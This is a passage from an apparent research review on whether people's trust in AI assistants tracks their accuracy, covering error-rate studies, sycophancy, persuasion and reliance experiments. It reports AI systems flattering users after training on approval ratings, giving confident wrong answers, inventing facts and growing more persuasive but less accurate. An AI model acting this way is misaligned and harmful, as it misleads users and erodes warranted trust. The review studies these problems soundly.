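Outside them, Lange's rule may be too strict. Suppose nobody has measured the assistant's accuracy on herbal supplements, but it is almost certainly between 75% and 85%. If the woman withholds deference and uses her own judgment, which is right 70% of the time, she will make more mistakes. Withholding deference makes sense if she can ask a pharmacist or safely do without the supplement. If she has to choose now and has no better source, she should probably follow the assistant, without being very confident that it is right.

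### Helping users know when to defer

Users can't discover most of the relevant facts themselves, so a developer who accepted this view would have to provide them. It would publish the assistant's validated domains, defined narrowly enough to be useful. "Health" is too broad, while "interactions between common painkillers and blood pressure tablets in adults without kidney disease" lets the woman see whether the results apply to her. *Credible LLMs* (2025), a set of lecture slides, likewise lists clearly marking fields of expertise and addressing gaps in reliable information among the requirements for credible AI advice. The assistant should include the relevant domains with its answer, because the woman is unlikely to look them up before asking about her back.

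The developer should also publish the accuracy of the alternatives. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, users have good reason to defer to it when they would be right 70% of the time on their own, but little reason when they can easily phone a pharmacist who is right 98% of the time. A favourable comparison isn't enough, as Al and Sue show, so users also need the assistant's error rate.

Showing users where sources disagree would help them apply the condition about conflicting authorities. If the official leaflet warns against the combination and the assistant considers it safe, the woman should see both before she takes anything. The sources must be reasonably independent. When two sources that are each right 90% of the time agree, the answer is right about 99% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time if they make the same errors. A second assistant trained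 on much the same text may therefore add less than it seems to. The developer should also leave out poor sources or mark them clearly, since a prominent objection from an anonymous forum post could lead her to reject a good answer.

Finally, the assistant should make it easy for users to supply missing facts. Lange suggests that people with evidence the system may have overlooked can give it that evidence and ask for a new assessment, or weigh the evidence against the system's conclusion themselves. Asking again is usually better for a layperson, because the assistant is more likely to have information about what the fact implies. She should mention the fact neutrally, because a leading question invites sycophancy. A developer could test whether the assistant handles new facts properly by adding them to questions with known answers. In a question about a drug, for example, the assistant should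 change its answer if the user mentions kidney disease and that matters for the drug, but not if she mentions that she is left-handed.

But a user who doesn't realise that her kidneys are relevant won't mention them, so the assistant has to ask. A good pharmacist asks a few questions before recommending a painkiller, and an assistant could do the same, asking only about facts that would reverse its answer so that people don't give up halfway. Neither could learn of an undiagnosed illness by asking, and the most either could do is suggest a blood test before the user starts taking painkillers regularly.

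## Does trust in assistants follow their accuracy?

If people trusted accurate assistants more than inaccurate ones, and trusted each one less on subjects where it often fails, their confidence in an answer would be a rough guide to when to check it. Testing whether people's trust follows accuracy in this way first requires knowing how often assistants are wrong, which depends heavily on the kind of question and on what the testers count as an error.

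### How often answers are wrong

The best-known figure comes from a study of news answers coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and led by the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them (EBU, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025).

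An answer could count towards the 45% even if everything in it was true, for example if it credited a statement to the wrong newspaper. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%. Some answers had both. The journalists also marked answers down for presenting opinion as fact or leaving out context. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

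The figures are also getting old. The journalists evaluated answers in June and July 2025, according to the accompanying BBC/EBU toolkit, and used the free consumer versions of the assistants (Search Engine Journal, *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*). Developers have since replaced those models. The rate of significant issues on questions about BBC news had already fallen from 51% to 37% between the BBC's first study and this one (ASIS International). In August 2025 OpenAI said that, in its own test, the standard version of GPT-5 gave 44% fewer answers with a major factual error than GPT-4o. But a Polish replication presented in January 2026 still found results close to the international ones (Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*), and the EBU was still citing the 45% figure that July (Advanced Television, *EBU calls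 for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026)). The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they compete with assistants for audiences.

In an independent 2026 test, the startup Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which may make mistakes too. The measure is also demanding for long answers. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, there is a 33% chance that at least one is wrong.

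Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many of the answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, or answered the same question inconsistently. The Open Data Institute also found high levels of inconsistency in answers about public services. A user who has verified one answer may therefore get a wrong one when she asks the same question again.

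An assistant's record on one subject can also be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Gemini came last in the news study but had the highest accuracy score, 67%, when the consumer organisation Which? tested assistants on money questions. ChatGPT and Perplexity had the lowest, at 58%. In the Which? test, ChatGPT invented a savings product, and Copilot quoted a capital gains tax rate that had lapsed in October 2024.

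Assistants can have high error rates and still do better than the alternatives. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Someone who avoids chatbots because they make mistakes could end up using a less accurate source.

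### Style, length and confidence

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*. The researchers told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one prompt from a prepared list, received an answer containing false information, and rated the chatbot's credibility. Some participants got a highly conversational answer and others a less conversational one.

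The participants found the more conversational chatbot more credible, even when its claims were absurd. One answer said that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar think that conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition. Sundar adds that a reply to someone's exact question seems tailored to them. (The experiment also tested ways for users to verify the answers.)

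This is good evidence that style can raise trust without any gain in accuracy. It doesn't show that accuracy makes no difference, because every answer was false. Each participant also rated one answer to a question from a list, and so had less reason to be careful than someone asking about her own illness.

The evidence on human-like cues, such as a name or a voice, is less settled. The rapid review of AI in healthcare found that such cues raised patients' trust. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* describes a theoretical model in which they can also lower it. In the model, people expect a failure to feel more like betrayal if the system seems to act for itself, and that expectation can outweigh the appeal of a human manner. They also judge such a system on its own apparent character and pay less attention to its designer. The model still needs testing. Whichever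 effect is stronger, giving an assistant a name doesn't change how accurately it answers drug questions.

The length of an explanation has a similar effect on trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

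More worryingly, Forum AI reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. If this is right, users who judge news answers by their polish will do worse than if they ignored it. One possible reason is that polished answers make more claims. If each claim has a 98% chance of being correct, an answer with five claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, while an answer with 20 has about a 33% chance.

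An assistant's expressed confidence would be a useful cue if it were confident mainly when it was right. But the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that leading models still "give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded a model's explanations to reflect its internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So expressed confidence, unlike a chatty style, can be made to follow accuracy.

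### Errors people notice, and names they know

People respond to accuracy when they can see it. The review *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* reports that a system's perceived ability is one of the main predictors of trust in it, and that trust falls quickly after errors, especially on tasks that people consider easy. Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people bet on whether an AI system's answers were right. A few confident but wrong answers damaged people's trust, which recovered very slowly.

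The players in that game learned whether each answer was right. The woman with the blood pressure tablets usually won't, so her trust can respond only to the errors she notices, which may not be representative of all the errors. Suppose an old model gets 15 of 100 answers wrong, and five of those errors are obvious, such as bad arithmetic. A new model gets ten wrong, but only one is obvious. Total errors have fallen by a third, but the errors she notices have fallen by four-fifths, so her trust will probably rise more than the improvement justifies. The new model still makes nine errors she can't see, compared with ten before.

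Users can also trust an assistant less than its accuracy warrants. If an assistant miscounts the letters in a word, a user may stop asking it about tax, even if it answers tax questions well. A mistake on an easy question is good evidence about harder questions only if assistants that make one kind of error also tend to make the other.

Familiar institutions can raise trust as well. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey which found that people's trust in an AI answer depends on which news brands it cites. The article appeared in Press Gazette, a trade paper for journalists, and the conclusion suits its readers. Still, some newspapers are more reliable than others, so it is sensible to judge an answer by the brands it cites, provided they really published what the assistant attributes to them. The EBU study found serious sourcing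 problems in 31% of answers. A reader who sees a respected newspaper's name beside a false claim may believe the claim and then blame the newspaper for it. She could check the source by opening the link, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

Trust in AI companies doesn't seem to explain why people use assistants. In a June 2026 CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% of Americans trusted companies developing AI "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. Manzini and colleagues would call this a lack of alignment trust in developers. Many of these people probably use chatbots anyway, since about half of American adults do.

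### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy can come from training. If developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, and people rate agreement highly, the model learns to agree.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas and endorsing harmful decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Results from OpenAI's standard tests and from a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

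In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with people giving advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the assistant more, and were more willing to use it again.

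Personal quarrels often have no agreed right answer, so these experiments don't directly measure how much people trust factually wrong answers. They do show that people can rate an assistant more highly for encouraging them when it should have made them think again.

The same problem arises with factual questions. Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets about 70 right. A frank assistant agrees with 90% of her right answers and 40% of her wrong ones. A sycophantic assistant agrees with 98% of her right answers and 80% of her wrong ones.

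| | Frank assistant | Sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree with her | 75 | 93 |
| Assistant's correct answers | 81 | 75 |
| Chance that she is right when it agrees | 84% | 74% |

If she gives a thumbs-up whenever the assistant agrees with her, the less accurate assistant gets 18 more thumbs-ups. Its agreement is also much weaker evidence that she is right. It raises the probability only from 70% to 74%, though she may feel she has had a second opinion.

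Developers can reduce sycophancy. In OpenAI's early measurements of real conversations in August 2025, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These figures depend on what the company counted as sycophancy. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users complained that they missed the old model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Some users missed its warmth or writing style rather than its flattery, but the episode shows that a developer can face pressure from its customers when it makes an assistant less agreeable.

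### Persuasion

Assistants can also be very good at changing people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The effect therefore extended beyond questionnaire answers.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and checked the accuracy of the models' claims. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information. The training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Someone who judged the models by how convinced she felt would therefore have favored methods that produced more errors.

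The UK's AI Security Institute reports more reassuringly that people who researched political issues with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, gaining almost exactly as much as people who used internet search. This held for all four issues, even when the researchers told the chatbot to be more persuasive. The two findings are compatible because a model tuned to persuade can make more false claims while most of its claims remain true, so its users still learn something. The danger grows if someone uses the same methods on a model meant to mislead.

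### How many people trust assistants

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and found that 49% used AI chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, including 24% who did so daily. Pew asked non-users about possible reasons (questionnaire, Pew Research Center, 2026). "I don't trust them to give accurate information" was a major reason for 45% of them and a minor one for another 30%. Larger shares gave lack of interest or worries about personal data as major reasons.

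Worldwide, 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The figures come from a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, described in the Reuters Institute's main report (2026). Only 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't.

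The gap in trust between users and non-users has at least two possible explanations. People may try chatbots, find the answers good, and come to trust them. Or people who already trust technology may be more likely to start using chatbots. Trust would be a response to accuracy only in the first case, and surveying each person only once can't distinguish between the two.

Differences between countries are more informative. Press Gazette reports from the same survey that 6% of people in the UK trust AI answers, less than a third of the global figure. Yet the EBU study found similar problems regardless of language or territory. The studies cover different sets of countries, so the comparison is rough, but chatbots are unlikely to be only a third as reliable in Britain as they are globally. Attitudes to technology and to news in general are more likely causes of the low trust.

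People also use sources they say they don't trust. Two researchers at the University of Strathclyde surveyed 5,113 people in Britain, Denmark and Germany, according to mitk.am's *Եվրոպացի ընտրողները ընտրությունների վերաբերյալ տեղեկատվություն ստանալու համար դիմում են արհեստական բանականությանը* (2026). In the survey, 29% trusted chatbots as a source of political information and 61% did not. But 65% of those aged 18 to 24 had used one for a political purpose, and fact-checking was among the main reasons people gave for using chatbots.

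Health questions show a similar pattern. In a Pew survey reported by Healthcare Dive, only 18% of people who got health information from chatbots rated it extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found it very convenient. In June 2026, Pew asked about helpfulness instead. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of American adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. Of these people, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% found it unhelpful. The surveys defined health users differently, so the 47% and 18% aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many people find answers helpful without being sure they are accurate. Of all American adults, 15% use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, and a wrong answer could delay treatment.

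People who report low trust in assistants in these surveys may still be influenced by what an assistant tells them. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* cites a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by about as much after advice from either. The surveys also ask about chatbots in general. To find out whether trust follows accuracy, researchers would have to ask the same people about several assistants and several subjects, then compare their answers with test results for each.

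### Which causes of trust follow accuracy

Of the things that affect people's trust in assistants, the errors they notice are the most closely tied to accuracy, but people miss many errors and may read too much into obvious ones. Expressed confidence and cited sources are currently unreliable signs of accuracy, though they could become better ones if developers made assistants express confidence and cite sources honestly. The experiments don't suggest that a conversational style, a human manner or extra length makes an answer more likely to be right. Agreement with the user is a worse sign of accuracy, because an assistant can win more approval by repeating the user's mistakes.

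This evidence supports the factual premise of Zanotti's practical argument against encouraging trust, which is that many influences on trust have little to do with whether a system deserves it. It doesn't show that people generally trust assistants too much. A British voter who refuses to ask a chatbot about a foreign rumour may trust it too little, and the search engine she uses instead may be more likely to repeat the rumour. The evidence also neither strengthens nor weakens the argument about machines' motives.

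Trust can still be understood as reliance with less checking, but users can't use their own sense of confidence to set the error rate in the checking rule. The traveller may feel 99% sure of a refund answer because it was long, friendly and what he hoped to hear. If the assistant is right 95% of the time on such questions, he will value a check at a fifth of its true worth and skip one he should have made.

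Deference has the same difficulty, because before they defer, users must recognise that an assistant is better informed than they are. Some assistants are, at least on some subjects, but a fluent and agreeable one will seem so whether or not it is. Both views therefore need the independent evidence that Manzini and colleagues want, but publishing it won't be enough if people still judge answers by their style. An auditor could report that an assistant gets one in ten drug questions about people with kidney disease wrong, and the woman with the tablets might still believe its answer because it was clear and kind. For errors that serious, the developer would do better to correct the answers, or stop the assistant from giving them, than to count on her trusting it less.

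## Can users tell which answers to reject?

A user who recognised an assistant's wrong answers could use it safely even if her overall trust in it didn't match its accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance on AI, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that depends on this ability. Neither a user's average level of trust nor the share of answers she follows measures the ability.

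Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, and a user decides whether to follow each answer.

| | She follows | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **80 right answers** | 74 | 6 |
| **20 wrong answers** | 16 | 4 |

Two users can follow the same share of an assistant's answers but differ in how well they spot its errors. Suppose each gets 100 answers, 80 of them right, and follows 90, which makes both look only slightly too trusting. The first user rejects four of the 20 wrong answers and six right ones, while the second rejects ten wrong answers and no right ones.

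The user in the table does a little better than chance, since ten random rejections would catch about two errors and discard eight right answers. But her rejections benefit her only if acting on a wrong answer harms her more than 1.5 times as much as acting on a right answer helps her. Otherwise she would do better to follow every answer.

### Answer, see the advice, answer again

The table doesn't show what the user would have said on her own. When she follows a right answer, the assistant may have corrected her, or she may have already thought the same. Researchers separate these cases with the judge-advisor design, in which a participant answers a question, sees the advice, and answers again. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) notes that the initial answer also lets researchers compare the final result with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone,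 and with the best possible combination of what both know.

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) describes work by Schemmer and colleagues, who use this design to calculate two rates. The first is how often a person who began with a wrong answer switches to the right one when the advice is right. The second is how often a person who began with the right answer keeps it when the advice is wrong. Someone who rarely switches in the first case is underrelying on the advice, and someone who rarely keeps their answer in the second is overrelying on it.

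In the earlier example of 100 drug questions, the assistant was right and the woman wrong on 27, and she was right and the assistant wrong on seven. Suppose she switches to the assistant's answer in 18 of the 27 cases (67%) and keeps her own in two of the seven (29%). She finishes with 83 right answers, which is 13 more than she would get alone but seven fewer than if she had followed the assistant every time. To do better than the assistant, even if she accepted 90% of its useful corrections, she would also need to keep her own answer in about 39% of the cases where she was right and it was wrong.

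The design only works when people already have an answer, and many people consult an assistant because they don't. Committing to an answer may also make participants think harder than they would outside the study, or make them more stubborn.

### Experiments with planted errors

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They looked for it in three experiments using problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people immediately think it costs ten.

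In one experiment, Shaw and Nave had 359 people solve seven such problems in a university laboratory. They gave 238 of them an assistant based on GPT-4o, which people could choose to consult. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. People consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time, so they could tell the two apart only to some extent.

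The 79.8% figure overstates how often the assistant misled people. People without an assistant failed to solve 54% of the problems, probably often because they gave the same tempting answer as the faulty assistant. Shaw and Nave didn't ask for an answer before the advice, so they can't separate the people the assistant misled from those who would have made the same mistake without it. Comparing the groups shows the effect of the advice more clearly. People solved 45.8% of the problems without an assistant, 71.0% when an accurate assistant was available, and 31.5% when a faulty one was. Faulty advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

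Average confidence was 77% among people with the assistant and 65% among those without it. Confidence did not fall significantly as people received faulty advice on more problems. People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow faulty advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. These participants solved fewer problems, but there was no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how well people distinguished correct from faulty advice. Even people with unlimited time distinguished them poorly, following 80.3% of the correct advice and 74.6% of the faulty advice.

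The remaining experiment tested whether people do better when they have a reason to be careful. Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online and offered some of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also told these participants immediately after each problem whether they had solved it.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
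| Rejected faulty advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Both figures improved, so people didn't simply become more suspicious of everything, but they still followed more than half of the faulty advice. The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement, since the same people received both. This matters outside the laboratory, where people may have a lot at stake but no one to tell them that the last answer was wrong.

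"Surrender" is also a stronger word than the results justify. The word describes how someone thinks, but Shaw and Nave applied it whenever a person consulted the assistant and followed a wrong answer. Someone who worked hard on a problem and found the assistant's explanation convincing would still count. Wharton Executive Education (2026), at the researchers' own business school, reports their claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. That claim is too broad to establish through experiments with seven puzzles.

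### From planted errors to ordinary use

Researchers plant errors so that they know which answers are wrong and have enough of them to study. Shaw and Nave's results are good evidence that many people will accept a confident wrong answer even when a minute of arithmetic would have exposed the mistake. Answers were easier to check in these experiments than in ordinary use, because the woman with the blood pressure tablets can't work out by reasoning alone whether two drugs interact.

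The results don't show how often assistants mislead people in daily life. About half of the assistant's answers were wrong, far more than most users would tolerate, and GPT-4o is now an old model. People at home also choose their own questions, know something about the subject, and can consult other sources, whereas Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. These differences could make people more or less careful. People might take more care over their own pension than over a puzzle about a bat and a ball. They might also take less care with an assistant that is usually right, because they would have fewer chances to learn that it can be wrong.

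Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in an assistant's answers to more familiar tasks. Their 77 participants ranked items by how useful they would be for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The assistant's ranking was wrong, its summary altered facts from the article, and its travel advice contained false prices and places. The researchers recorded every click, scroll and keystroke, then looked for patterns of behaviour associated with keeping more of the errors.

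In the trip-planning task, people who overrelied heavily typically copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who overrelied less did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the trip and article tasks, some of the more careful people spent time reading the task before turning to the assistant. One described trying to imagine visiting Copenhagen. Having some idea of the answer in advance seems to give people something to compare the assistant's answer with.

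In the ranking task, a group of only nine people paused, apparently because they doubted the assistant, and then took their doubts to the assistant itself, typing and revising follow-up questions. They were still among those who overrelied on it most. One participant explained that they had discussed the disagreement with the assistant and "it convinced me." Liu and colleagues had told the assistant to defend its errors, so it was more stubborn than an ordinary assistant would be. An assistant that gives in whenever a user objects wouldn't help much either, because it would abandon right answers as well as wrong ones.

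These behaviours are clues and don't establish a cause. Participants had 15 minutes per task, and the researchers had instructed them to use the assistant, so some of the copying may have been a way to finish on time. Liu and colleagues sorted the recordings into 154 groups and focused on the 18 with the clearest links to high or low overreliance. Some of those 18 contained very few people, and the researchers say they don't have enough data to predict who will overrely.

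### Doubting, checking and relying

The nine hesitant participants doubted an answer without successfully checking it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) argue in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that researchers often treat such steps as one. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer might be wrong or need checking) from verification (comparing it with another source), and both from reliance. Their review covers assistants that organisations offer to their own customers, patients, students or staff, such as an airline's chatbot. One of the three authors works for a consultancy.

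Suppose the traveller with the $250 ticket suspects that the assistant is wrong about his refund. He checks the fare conditions, misreads them, and cancels the ticket. A researcher who recorded only the cancellation would count this as overreliance and might conclude that the traveller had been careless, even though he had tried to verify the answer. He needed clearer fare conditions, whereas someone who never doubted the answer would need a different kind of help.

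All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Blanchard and colleagues also found few studies of real customers using an organisation's own assistant, so nobody yet knows whether people scrutinise an airline's chatbot less than a general assistant because it carries the airline's name. Nobody yet knows whether people are more careful with some subjects than others either, because researchers usually kept to one subject in each study, for example by asking only medical questions.

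The review also warns against treating satisfaction as a sign of good judgement. In one experiment it describes, people shopping for cars were happier with an AI search tool than with ordinary search, even when they made less accurate decisions with it.

### When the model knows and the user still gets it wrong

People can also fail to benefit from an assistant without overrelying on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports an Oxford trial in which 1,298 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios that doctors had written. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was usually a search engine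 or a trusted health website.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using their ordinary sources chose the right course of action about as often as people using the models, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

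The models lost part of their advantage because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16. As a result, the models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with at least 91% when they saw the whole scenario. They lost much of the rest because users didn't pass on what the models had told them. Under 34.5% of users' final answers included a relevant condition, so about half or more of the people who received a right suggestion must have left it out.

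Users weren't good at choosing among the suggestions either. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Users listed an average of 1.3, and 39% were right. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have been only slightly worse. One participant judged by tone, explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a cleverer method, holding back a detail from the scenario and then using it to test the model's suggestions.

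Some of these omissions are underreliance, since people were given a right answer and didn't use it. Others may be oversights, because someone who reads three possible diagnoses and remembers one hasn't necessarily rejected the other two. People also had reason to doubt the models. When two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

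Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 to imagine being ill, and collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are well out of date. Newer models may ask better questions and give more consistent advice. But a model that already scores 95% on the first measure in the table has little room to improve there, and most of the loss happened when people used the models. Neither examination scores nor tests in which a language model plays the patient, a common substitute for human testing, would have revealed this problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did.

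### Right answers that people don't use

Shaw and Nave's experiments also contain evidence of underreliance. When an accurate assistant was available, people could have solved every problem by asking it and following its advice, but they solved only 71%. They didn't consult it on 46% of those problems, and when they did, they rejected 7.3% of its correct advice. In the experiment with time pressure, 170 of the 485 participants used the assistant once or not at all.

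Avoiding the assistant was reasonable in this experiment, since half of its answers were wrong. Across all the problems, people with access to it solved about 51%, compared with 46% for those without it. Someone who followed every answer would have solved about 50%, so people with access gained very little from deciding for themselves when to use it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists several reasons people refuse good advice, including confidence in their ability to decide without help and a general belief that an AI's advice is inferior. But *Do Students Rely on AI?* reports that Schemmer and colleagues found that people who were confident in their initial answer relied more on themselves, particularly when that answer was right. A user's confidence in her own knowledge may therefore be a better guide to which answers to reject than the assistant's confident tone.

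Underreliance is also harder to notice than overreliance. A person who follows a wrong answer about a refund will eventually see the charge on her card, but someone who ignores a correct answer may never learn that she could have gotten her money back.

### What people say about checking

If people can't recognise errors by reading an answer, they have to compare it with something else. Estimates of how often they do this depend greatly on how researchers ask. In a survey for the Merck Manuals, a series of medical reference works, 90% of people said they check what AI tells them. In a 2026 survey by UK publishers, 26% said they click on the sources. In a small sample reported in a JMIR digital health journal, 12 of 63 people had cross-checked the answers they received.

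The sponsors have an interest in these results. A publisher of medical reference works gains if people look things up, and news publishers lose visitors when readers stop at the AI's answer. This may have influenced which questions they asked, though it doesn't make either figure false. The JMIR sample has no such obvious slant, but it is very small, with only 63 people. Even if they were typical of all users, the true share who cross-check could plausibly be from 11% to 30%.

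The three figures may also be measuring different things. Someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say that she checks. She might phone a pharmacist without clicking on a source, or open a source and read only its headline. People also tend to overstate habits they know they should have. The 90% is therefore best taken as the share of people who think they should check, or sometimes do, and it is weak evidence that nine in ten answers are checked at all. None of the figures measures whether people check the answers where a mistake would do the most harm, as the checking rule recommends.

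Users may check answers more often when checking is easy. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners, who said they turned to language models before documentation or colleagues but still verified the results. This too is self-report, and the researchers set out to explore people's experiences, not to measure how common they are. But programmers can check answers more easily than most users. They can run the code and often see within seconds that it doesn't work, whereas someone who asks about a drug combination can't safely test the answer by trying it.

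### How much a user's doubt is worth

Shaw and Nave's rates give a rough estimate of how much a user learns from her own sense that an answer is right or wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and people accept and reject them at the same rates as in the experiments. The middle column uses the rates from the laboratory experiment with 359 people, and the right-hand column uses the rates for people who received a bonus and feedback.

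| | Laboratory rates | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 69 | 74 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 21 |
| Wrong answers followed | 40 | 29 |
| Chance that a rejected answer is wrong | 13% | 22% |
| Chance that a followed answer is wrong | 4.3% | 3.2% |

The rates would probably change if errors were this rare, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. When a user doubts an answer, the chance that it is wrong rises from 5% to 13%, so it is still much more likely to be right. When the user has no doubts, the chance falls only to 4.3%. Doubt is therefore a good reason to check an answer but a poor reason to reject it, and a lack of doubt is hardly any reason to skip checking.

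By the checking rule, reading the fare conditions would be worth about $20 to the traveller when he doubts the refund answer and $7 when he doesn't. Both are more than the $3 that reading costs him, so he should read the conditions either way.

At the laboratory rates, people's rejections would be right more often than not only if the assistant were wrong more than about 27% of the time, or about 16% with a bonus and feedback. This supports the track-record argument for deferring to accurate assistants, at least when the user has no special information. Shaw and Nave's experiments didn't test Lange's exception for users who have information the assistant lacks, because participants saw the same puzzles as the assistant. The Oxford trial came closer to testing it, since only the participants could read the full scenario, and many of them left out details the model needed when they described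 it.

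## Which disclosures and interface changes improve reliance?

Users' own doubts are a poor guide to which answers are wrong, so developers try to help by adding warnings, links, statements of confidence and other features to the interface. A feature that makes people follow fewer wrong answers may also make them reject more right ones, so it should be judged on both effects.

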